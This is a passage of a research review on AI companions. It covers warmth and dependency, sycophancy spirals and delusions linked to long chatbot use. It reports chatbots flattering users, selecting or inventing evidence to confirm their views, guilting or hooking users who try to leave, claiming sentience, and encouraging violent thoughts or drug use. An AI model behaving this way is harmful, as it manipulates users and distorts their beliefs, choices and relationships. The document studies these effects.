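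new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ (lambda) set how warm the model was. At 1 it was at its warmest, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The other two versions used 0.5 and −0.5.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but a participant can undo them by asking the model to talk like a close friend. When the researchers simulated such requests, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

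The vector also increased sycophancy, however. In the team's tests, sycophantic answers rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The warm versions in the trial were probably more sycophantic too, so the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of agreement.

### Liking and wanting over four weeks

After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. The two warm versions scored 11 points higher than the two cold ones for engagingness in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Participants rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones at any stage.

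People got only slightly tired of the warm models, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, so about half of the change came from people getting to like a formal chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier three-week study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people also became less attracted to an older chatbot, Mitsuku, as they got to know it.

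Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking participants every Friday how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". What they call separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones. Over the same weeks, participants' sense of being understood by the AI and connected to it fell by a little under 2 points a week. That sense also fell slightly faster with the warm versions, although they still scored 10 points higher on average.

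Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, which makes it less clear evidence of growing desire. People can be sad when an evening class ends even if they didn't want it more each week. Sadness is also only a rough measure of wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that this kind of wanting can be unconscious, so a questionnaire could miss it.

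Two other results don't depend on sadness in the final week. At first, people who discussed emotional topics liked the model about 4 points more than people who discussed politics, but this difference wore off. Yet they came to rely on it more, meaning that they wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acted on what it had told them. The gap in reliance grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

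At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future, after the researchers accounted for their answers at the start. For emotional topics, the difference was 7.5 points. Among the 1,506 people who had only one conversation, neither factor had a significant effect a month later.

These are intentions, and the trial paid people to come back each weekday, so it doesn't show whether they would have returned unpaid.

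### The dose with the strongest pull

The chatbot with a λ of 0.5 scored highest on engagingness, attachment and interest in future companionship, and participants were most likely to see it as a friend. Scores were lower at a λ of 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when they see robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may put people off in a similar way.

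On the same scale, the typical model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.3, close to the level with the strongest pull. This rough estimate suggests that people's exposure in the trial was similar to what they would get from ordinary products.

Giving the model a memory of past conversations made surprisingly little difference to attachment, though participants clearly noticed the memory. Even without it, they rated the warm versions 13 points higher than the cold ones at remembering them, so friendliness seems to create some of the impression of being known.

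### Saying goodbye

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took more time and earned no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. Their separation distress averaged 66 out of 100, compared with 36 among those who left without saying goodbye.

Some of this is surely politeness, since people also say "please" and "thank you" to machines. To estimate how much, the team offered the same choice to people who had only one conversation. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. This implies that roughly 28% of the single-conversation group said goodbye, so the month-long group was about 1.6 times as likely to do so, not twice as likely.

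The team didn't randomly assign people to a month of daily chats or a single conversation, and those who sign up for the month and finish it may already be fonder of chatbots. It did randomly assign the warm and cold versions, but on average goodbyes didn't differ significantly between them. Many people said goodbye to both the moderately warm version and the coldest, and 16% of those who said it to the coldest felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. The goodbye test supports the idea that people become attached over time, but it is weaker evidence that warmth is the reason.

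### Beliefs about consciousness

Participants who talked to a warm version rated it 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, one of the largest effects in the trial. This view formed within the first week and then stayed about the same.

Their beliefs about AI in general changed too. After a month with a warm version, people said that AI assistants seemed 11 points more conscious on a 100-point scale. They also gave 5 points more credence to the idea that AI really is conscious and has feelings, although most still thought it isn't. One conversation had no measurable effect on this second belief. The 5-point change is small, but it came from five to ten minutes a day with a chatbot people hadn't chosen. Someone who partly believes that a companion has feelings may find it harder to stop talking to it.

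### The 23% who wanted it more and liked it less

Averages can hide strong individual reactions, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each participant. They combined engagingness and likeability into a measure of liking, used separation distress as the measure of wanting, and grouped participants by whether each measure had risen or fallen.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
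| Liking rose | 45% | 14% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 18% |

The team describes the 23% as showing signals of dependency formation, a phrase that could easily mislead because the sorting used only the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell by a point while their sadness rose by a point counts the same as someone who became miserable without the chatbot. The 23% also covers all five versions, including the coldest. Most participants (59%) came to like their model more over the month.

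The researchers report that one extra person would show the pattern for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of people showed the pattern with a warm model and 21% with a cold one. Most of the people who showed it with a warm model would therefore probably have shown it with a cold one too.

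The effect was larger when people discussed emotional topics with a warm model, the combination closest to real companionship. It amounted to one extra person in 11, or 9 percentage points, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold model. The evidence for this combined effect is also statistically stronger than the evidence for warmth alone. The test for warmth alone counted only evidence in the predicted direction (p = 0.025), and a two-sided test would have put the result right at the threshold of significance.

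Epidemiologists call such a figure the "number needed to harm", but "harm" here means only the pattern itself. The researchers found no sign that the warm versions damaged people's health.

### No better after a month

The lack of a clear benefit to emotional or social health makes it harder to defend something that people want more while enjoying it less. A month with a warm version made no difference to emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00 SD), and no significant difference to social health, which covered loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD). Warm versions did leave people in a slightly better mood straight after a chat, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

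The topic of conversation mattered more than the AI's warmth. People who spent the month discussing their feelings ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed UK politics. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had a single conversation, to find out whether discussing feelings had done harm or discussing politics had done good. The emotional health of those who discussed their feelings was about the same as that of the single-conversation group, while those who discussed politics were a little better off.

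The researchers therefore suggest that talking about feelings didn't hurt people but took time they might have spent better. This suggestion relies on the comparison that wasn't randomised, and the published figures for the politics group are slightly inconsistent. The estimate is 0.09 SD, but its confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.25, when it should be centred on the estimate.

### How training can favour a good first impression

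Preference training could make a chatbot moderately warm without anyone planning it, because the people who compare replies usually see only one short conversation. They can judge whether a reply is pleasant now, but not whether they would still enjoy that style in a month or whether it would do them any good.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warm model has its greatest advantage at the start. Suppose that a friendlier style raises ratings by 11 points on the first day and 4 points after a month because it is more engaging, but also makes answers vaguer, which lowers ratings by 6 points throughout. A developer who collects ratings on the first day will see a net gain of 5 points and make the model friendlier, even without intending to make anyone dependent. If the developer waited a month, they would see a net loss of 2 points and leave the model as it was.

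The team didn't train a model this way, so the explanation is an inference from how ratings changed. It fits the finding that recent models are close to the dose people like most, but developers may also make assistants friendly on purpose because customers ask for it.

Collecting ratings later would solve only part of the problem. After four weeks, people still found the warm versions slightly more engaging, so their ratings would still have favoured warmth, though less strongly. Engagement ratings also wouldn't have shown that health hadn't improved. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk and Summerfield argue for the broader aim of balancing users' immediate well-being against their long-term autonomy and their relationships with other people. The trial gives some reason to think this is commercially possible, since participants grew to like the more formal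 models.

### What happens when a user tries to leave

Companion apps can also keep people talking when they try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a farewell in 23% of conversations on Cleverbot and about 12% in two other datasets. People who had sent more messages were more likely to say goodbye, and more than half of the most engaged users did. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, while the app can still send a reply that changes their mind.

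The researchers then audited six popular apps. They held 200 short conversations in each app, ended each one with a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. The language model GPT-4o wrote the user's side of these conversations, although the paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells".

| App | Replies with a manipulative tactic |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
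| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average of the first five apps. Including Flourish, the student well-being app, lowers it to 31%. De Freitas has a stake in the company behind Flourish, and two of the authors classified the replies themselves, so an independent repeat of the audit would be useful.

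The researchers found six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user to answer a question, or mentioned something interesting to make them stay. Some described the character physically holding the user back, and a few carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

It isn't clear how much of this the companies intended. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas and colleagues talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may grab the user's arm because that is how such stories go. The researchers leave open whether the replies come from training, the developers' instructions or an unplanned side effect, but they point out that most of these companies earn more when people stay longer.

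### Do the tactics work?

To test the effect, the team had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The software replied with a plain farewell or one of five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies, imagined receiving it from an app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using that app.

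| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

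Every tactic kept people longer than a plain farewell did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the curiosity hook. The multiple is large because people who got a plain farewell sent almost nothing. The hook added about three messages and less than a minute and a half, which could still add up for someone who says goodbye to a companion every night.

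In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the hook were much more curious than those who got a plain farewell (about 68 points compared with 51), but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more, so enjoyment doesn't explain why people stayed. This is stronger evidence than the team's mediation analysis because people were randomly assigned to the groups. The hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on a relationship. It may not depend much on talking to an AI companion either, since most people would wait to hear "one more thing" from anybody.

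With the other tactics, people often stayed to object or to be polite. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In these, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, 43% answered politely, and 15% reacted badly, with replies such as "weirdo...". In the mediation analysis, anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, as one would expect if they paused only to tell the chatbot off.

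These experiments measured how long people stayed, but not whether they came back the next day. The needy and forceful replies might well drive users away, judging by how many said they would leave the app. The curiosity hook seems more dangerous because it kept people longest without making them more likely to want to leave the app, even though they rated it as manipulative.

### Attachment as an explanation

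De Freitas has since proposed that people return to companions because they form attachments to them, in the sense psychologists use for the bond between a child and a parent. Such a bond has four signs: people try to stay close to the one they are attached to, feel distress at separation, go to them for comfort (a safe haven) and gain the confidence to explore the world (a secure base).

The evidence for the first three signs is decent. In one study that De Freitas cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a pet. The relief from loneliness after a chat fits the idea of a safe haven. De Freitas admits that the evidence is weakest for the fourth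 sign, a secure base, which would matter most for a user's life outside the app.

Attachment explains why people might return even as the pleasure fades. Most people, for example, don't visit their parents mainly for excitement. However, participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt less understood over time, whereas in a good relationship that feeling lasts or deepens.

De Freitas adds a second mechanism. When a companion appears hurt or needy, the user may feel responsible for it, so leaving means abandoning someone who seems to need help as well as giving up comfort. The farewell experiment gives this little support. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed, and of the five replies, the one that begged them not to leave held them for the shortest time. The mechanism is still plausible for a lonely person who has talked to the same companion for a year. The participants had known the chatbot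 for only fifteen minutes, so De Freitas predicts that such pleas will work better on users who are already attached, but nobody has yet tested this.

### Is it addiction?

Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis, as *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the psychiatrist Vasiliu (2026) also does not treat it as an established disorder, but suggests that emotional attachment and instant rewards may lead to compulsive use in vulnerable people.

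Researchers who do use the word "addiction" often rely on the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of behavioural addiction. The activity dominates a person's life (salience), it changes their mood, and they need more of it to get the same effect (tolerance). Stopping feels bad (withdrawal), the activity causes conflict with other people or goals, and attempts to quit fail (relapse).

A change in mood is weak evidence of addiction by itself, because music changes people's moods too. The evidence for tolerance is also weak. Drug users typically become more dependent at higher doses, but participants in the trial resisted the warmest model, and Kirk and colleagues cite this as a difference from addiction. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examined 318 posts by teenagers who felt they relied on Character.AI too much.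 Only five posts (1.6%) described needing more time or deeper engagement to feel satisfied, while 43 (13.5%) described a strong bond with the characters. If tolerance were typical of heavy use, more of these posts should have mentioned it.

Withdrawal is harder to judge because it looks much like grief. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, an article on what happens when people lose an AI they depend on for support, describes distress at a sudden loss as expected and distinguishes it from the symptoms of addiction. The sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured could be mild grief or mild withdrawal.

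Conflict and relapse are the best reasons to call this addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that a significant minority of the users it studied described both, and argues that chatbot addiction is a new kind of behavioural addiction. It distinguishes people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a companion, and people who can't stop asking questions. Only the second group fits the usual picture of a lonely person with an AI friend. Among the teenagers' posts, 24 (7.6%) described damaged or neglected relationships and 16 (5%) described giving up hobbies.

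These accounts show that some people have serious trouble stopping, but not how many, because people who feel addicted are more likely to post about it. Studies also classify symptoms differently. *Frictionless Love* (2026), which analysed 248,830 Reddit posts, relabels tolerance as "attachment to chatbot", while the study of teenagers counts attachment to characters as a form of salience. If fondness for a companion counts as a symptom, many contented users will look partly addicted.

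The evidence on ordinary users, however, weighs against addiction. Most people who were paid to try Replika stopped using it afterwards, which De Freitas takes as a reason to doubt that companions are inherently addictive. Chandra and colleagues' participants grew attached but not dependent, and about a quarter of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached again had stopped using it. Kirk and colleagues think displacement describes their results better than addiction, because participants gained nothing measurable from the time they spent but weren't clearly harmed either. But they warn that vulnerable users may fare worse.

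"Attachment" describes most people who keep returning to a companion better than "addiction" does, and it leaves open whether the bond is good for them. "Addiction" fits someone who has deleted and reinstalled the app three times and is losing sleep or friends over it. An attached user and an addicted one might both say they would be heartbroken if the service shut down, so a questionnaire about sadness alone can't distinguish them.

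## How can constant agreement change beliefs a little at a time?

Suppose a woman is hurt because a friend has cancelled dinner twice, and she tells a chatbot that the friend seems to have turned against her. The chatbot replies that her reading makes sense and that she deserves better. She feels a little surer, and the next evening she says the friend has been undermining her for months. The chatbot responds to what she tells it, so this time it supports the stronger claim. Her belief can grow this way without anyone intending to persuade her of it.

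### A worked example

Say that she starts out 60% sure that the friend is hostile. Her odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. She treats each agreement from the chatbot as weak evidence that she is right and multiplies her odds by 1.2:

new odds = old odds × 1.2

After one session her odds are 1.8, a probability of 64%. She is 79% sure after five sessions, 90% after ten, and 98% after twenty, though no single session changes her belief enough for her to notice.

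The multiplier depends on how often she thinks the chatbot would agree if the friend were hostile and if not. If she expects rates of 90% and 75%, each agreement should multiply her odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2. A disagreement should then multiply them by 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4, which cancels about five agreements. A chatbot that really agreed at these rates would tend to correct her over time if she were wrong.

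But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not she was right, its agreement was no evidence. The right multiplier is 1, and after twenty sessions she should still be 60% sure. She reaches 98% because she mistakes the chatbot's habit of agreeing for a judgement about her friend, and because it never corrects her by disagreeing.

A user who becomes more confident each time a chatbot agrees with her is counting the same evidence repeatedly. Even a chatbot with good judgement has only her account to go on, so its twentieth agreement adds little evidence beyond the first.

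This example only illustrates the mechanism. The 1.2 is invented, and a real user might get bored of the subject, or have lunch with the friend and find out that she has been ill.

### Can a careful reasoner be misled?

Researchers have published formal models of this loop. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that ran the five-week trial) simulates a user who follows the rules of probability perfectly. She starts out undecided about a false claim, such as that vaccines are dangerous. In each round she states an opinion, and the surer she is of a view, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one of them.

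An impartial chatbot picks a piece of evidence at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary. Because the user believes the chatbot is impartial, each report multiplies or divides her odds on the claim by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, she becomes 99% sure of the false claim once the reports in its favour outnumber the others by twelve.

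The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. When every reply was sycophantic, half of them did, and the other half became equally sure of the truth. Which belief they ended up with depended on the opinion they happened to state first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

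Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still select which true facts to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, because they could then estimate how sycophantic it was and discount its replies. Warned users were most at risk from a moderately sycophantic chatbot, since extreme sycophancy was easier to notice. They also found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made things up.

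Chandra and colleagues chose the numbers in the model arbitrarily, and the simulated user hears only from the chatbot, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model does show that good reasoning offers little protection to someone who is wrong about where her evidence comes from.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a similar result mathematically. In their model, the chatbot offers examples that fit the user's current theory. Averaged across many users, beliefs get no closer to the truth, but each user grows more certain of the theory she started with.

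They then tested the idea on 557 adults with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and received a new sequence. The chatbot was GPT-5.1, with different instructions for each group.

| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
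| --- | --- | --- |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses that the rule is "numbers going up by two" learns almost nothing from 8-10-12, while 2-8-14 would show her that she is wrong. GPT-5.1, given no instructions on which sequences to choose, had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. The group that saw random numbers lost a lot of confidence, which was reasonable, since most of them still hadn't found the rule. In that group, 16% left without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the confidence figures are less certain than the discovery rates.

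A fifth group had a chatbot that praised their thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which numbers to show. About 12% of them found the rule, so the choice of examples was probably a bigger obstacle than the praise. But the puzzle took five minutes and nobody had anything at stake. People may respond differently when the question is whether a friend still likes them.

### Political opinions

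Experiments on politics also suggest that people are swayed more by selected facts than by praise. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in all. Hedrih (2026) describes the method in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation about gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that questioned those views, or one with no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

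People who talked to the affirming chatbot became more extreme and more certain in their views, while those who talked to the questioning chatbot became less so. People also preferred the affirming chatbot and considered it unbiased, but they considered the questioning one highly biased. So they probably wouldn't have discounted the affirming chatbot's agreement the way the warned users did in Chandra and colleagues' model.

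The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, and others agreed or disagreed without giving any facts. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation explained how much they enjoyed the chat. If the same is true of personal matters, a companion could comfort someone who feels hurt by a friend without making her much surer that the friend is hostile, as long as it didn't also give her reasons to think so.

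The researchers measured attitudes just before and after a brief conversation, so the experiments don't show whether the change lasted or whether a second conversation would have added to it.

### Arguments with other people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers a subject closer to what people discuss with companions. The team first tested how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose 2,000 posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

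In the paper's main result, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean percentage points, because it matches the average of the differences for the three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47). On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, so the models' rate would be about 87%. These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action. On the advice questions, only 885 of the typical model's 3,027 replies did either.

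The team then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would think they were wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference an affirming reply made compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

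| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. This may be partly because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants still trusted the affirming chatbot more and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it.

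Kirk and colleagues' warm models were probably also more sycophantic, so their trial left open whether warmth or agreement caused the effects. Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately in their first experiment. A warm, human-like style didn't significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make up, but agreement changed both a lot. Telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken its effect, even though they rated AI advice as less trustworthy.

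These experiments compared affirmation only with criticism, because the team found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies making people humbler, and the effect of affirmation compared with no advice at all could be much smaller. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the researchers chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts for the live chats so that people's views had room to change. Firmly held views would probably change less.

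Together, the experiments support several steps of the loop. Chatbots often affirm people, affirmation makes people surer than criticism does, and people want to come back to the chatbot that affirmed them. The experiments don't show that people then return with a stronger version of the belief and become surer again. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, provides some evidence over a longer period, from a three-week study of a related outcome, how people approach their close relationships.

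### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and two outside co-authors looked for such patterns in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them. The ratings covered three kinds of distortion:

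- **Distorted beliefs:** the user comes to see reality less accurately. The chatbot might tell the woman that her friend is clearly jealous of her, which it can't know.
- **Distorted value judgements:** the user adopts moral judgements that don't reflect her own values. She might ask whether she should forgive her friend and accept the chatbot's verdict, although loyalty matters more to her than the verdict allows.
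- **Distorted actions:** the user acts against her own values. She might send a message ending the friendship that the chatbot wrote and she would never have written.

The researchers mainly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

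They found a pattern resembling the loop in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. The most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and in most cases the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The potential for distorted value judgements was usually steadier, with users asking for one verdict after another.

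This potential was also more common among users who showed signs of emotional attachment to Claude. That matters for AI companions, although the study can't show that attachment made these users easier to influence.

The finding about approval comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs up more often than average. People who leave ratings may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, the result fits the experiments, in which people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them.

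Training models on such ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 prompts written to tempt a model into unhelpful deference. They had a model write 32 replies to each prompt, then had a standard preference model, the kind developers use in preference training, choose among them. The preference model neither strongly favored nor strongly avoided replies that encouraged distortion.

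### Potential, actual distortion and slow change

A doctor could mislead a patient, because the patient relies on the doctor's knowledge, but most doctors don't. Similarly, a conversation with severe potential to mislead may leave the user's beliefs unchanged. The user might be venting, or might not believe what the chatbot says.

The researchers looked for signs that the user had adopted a false belief or regretted an action. They found signs of actually distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actually distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users thanked Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy, and some ended relationships because of it. Others sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me".

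Users also gave above-average approval to conversations with signs that beliefs had actually been distorted, but much lower than average approval to those with signs of distorted actions. People can regret sending a message once they see how the other person reacts, but a false belief seems true to the person who holds it. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect distorted beliefs.

The researchers consider their figures for actual distortion a lower bound, because many people act on a chatbot's advice and never mention it again. But rating errors could also make the figures too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of people's ratings, which still allows plenty of confusion between moderate and severe. Because these outcomes are so rare, a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations would change the totals a lot.

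A rate per conversation is also a poor guide to how many people are affected. If conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs were spread evenly across users, someone who had 500 conversations a year would have about a one in three chance of having at least one of this kind. If they are concentrated among a few users, most people will never have one and a few will have dozens.

Single transcripts are least useful for studying slow change. In the worked example, each of the woman's twenty conversations would show a chatbot agreeing with a believable complaint. A rater would probably rate each one mild or unproblematic, and her move from 60% to 64% wouldn't appear in the text. The rater also couldn't tell whether the friend was hostile, in which case the woman would be getting closer to the truth.

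In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI safety research in general, which mostly tests for problems visible in a single session. To detect a gradual shift, researchers would need to ask the same chatbot users about their beliefs at intervals and compare their answers with those of non-users.

### Delusions linked to long chatbot use

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Someone who is 98% sure that her friend is hostile isn't deluded if a sincere apology would change her mind. News reports often use the term "AI psychosis", but psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer "AI delusions" in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

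Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases of people becoming highly confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

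The clinical evidence is more limited. Moore and colleagues cite Pierre and colleagues' report on a single patient and Olsen and colleagues' review of psychiatric notes, which found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. A careful case report can establish that a delusion appeared after heavy chatbot use in someone with no known earlier episode, and that the chatbot encouraged it, but it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In the accountant's case, ketamine is an obvious alternative explanation, since it can itself distort a person's sense of reality.

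Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people whose conversations showed delusional thinking, using a language model to label the 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in about 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, though the researchers can't tell whether such messages prolonged the conversations or came up once people were deeply involved.

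These logs show that chatbots affirmed delusions over thousands of messages, which is hard to establish from a patient's memory. But the participants came forward because they or a family member felt that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. The study therefore can't show how common such conversations are, or how often similar ones do no harm.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used essentially the same logs to test whether users and chatbots influence each other. Their statistical model used earlier messages from both sides to predict whether the next message would endorse a delusion. It predicted users' messages significantly better when it included the chatbot's earlier messages. A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot's next reply. The chatbot's effect on the user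 was weaker but faded more slowly.

Although the chatbot's effect on the user faded comparatively slowly, half of it was gone in less than one turn. The effects add up only because the messages follow one another quickly, so the analysis doesn't measure influence from one week to the next. The strongest effect overall was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, the endorsement becomes part of the text its language model continues.

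Mehta and colleagues point out that their analysis establishes the order of events but doesn't prove cause. If a conversation stays on one delusional topic for an hour, the chatbot's last message will help predict the user's next one even if it had no influence on her. Human raters also judged that about a third of the user messages the software marked as delusional were not. These people might have developed delusions anyway, with the chatbot affecting only the content, much as radio and television appeared in earlier patients' delusions. An experiment could settle the question, but it would be unethical because it would involve trying to make people delusional.

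How often this happens is even less certain. Suppose a billion people use chatbots and one in 10,000 would develop a delusion in a given year for unrelated reasons. That would be 100,000 people, many of whom would have talked to a chatbot about it. A few hundred known cases therefore can't show whether chatbots have increased the total, especially since most cases probably go unreported. To find out, researchers would need to compare new cases among heavy users with those among similar people who don't use chatbots, and date the first symptoms in case the illness came before the heavy use.

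## Can a chatbot change users' values and choices without their noticing?

Some chatbots influence people because a developer has told them to, while others do so as a by-product of conversation. For example, a campaign group could instruct a chatbot to persuade people to support free trade. A companion that chats with a user about her day has no such instruction, but she might still follow its suggestions or gradually adopt its outlook. Most experiments test deliberate persuasion, because researchers then know which change to look for. Companion users probably encounter unplanned influence more often, but there is less evidence about it.

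Deliberate influence, however, takes only a few lines of hidden instructions, and companion apps already use such instructions to give each character a personality.

### Moral judgements after five minutes

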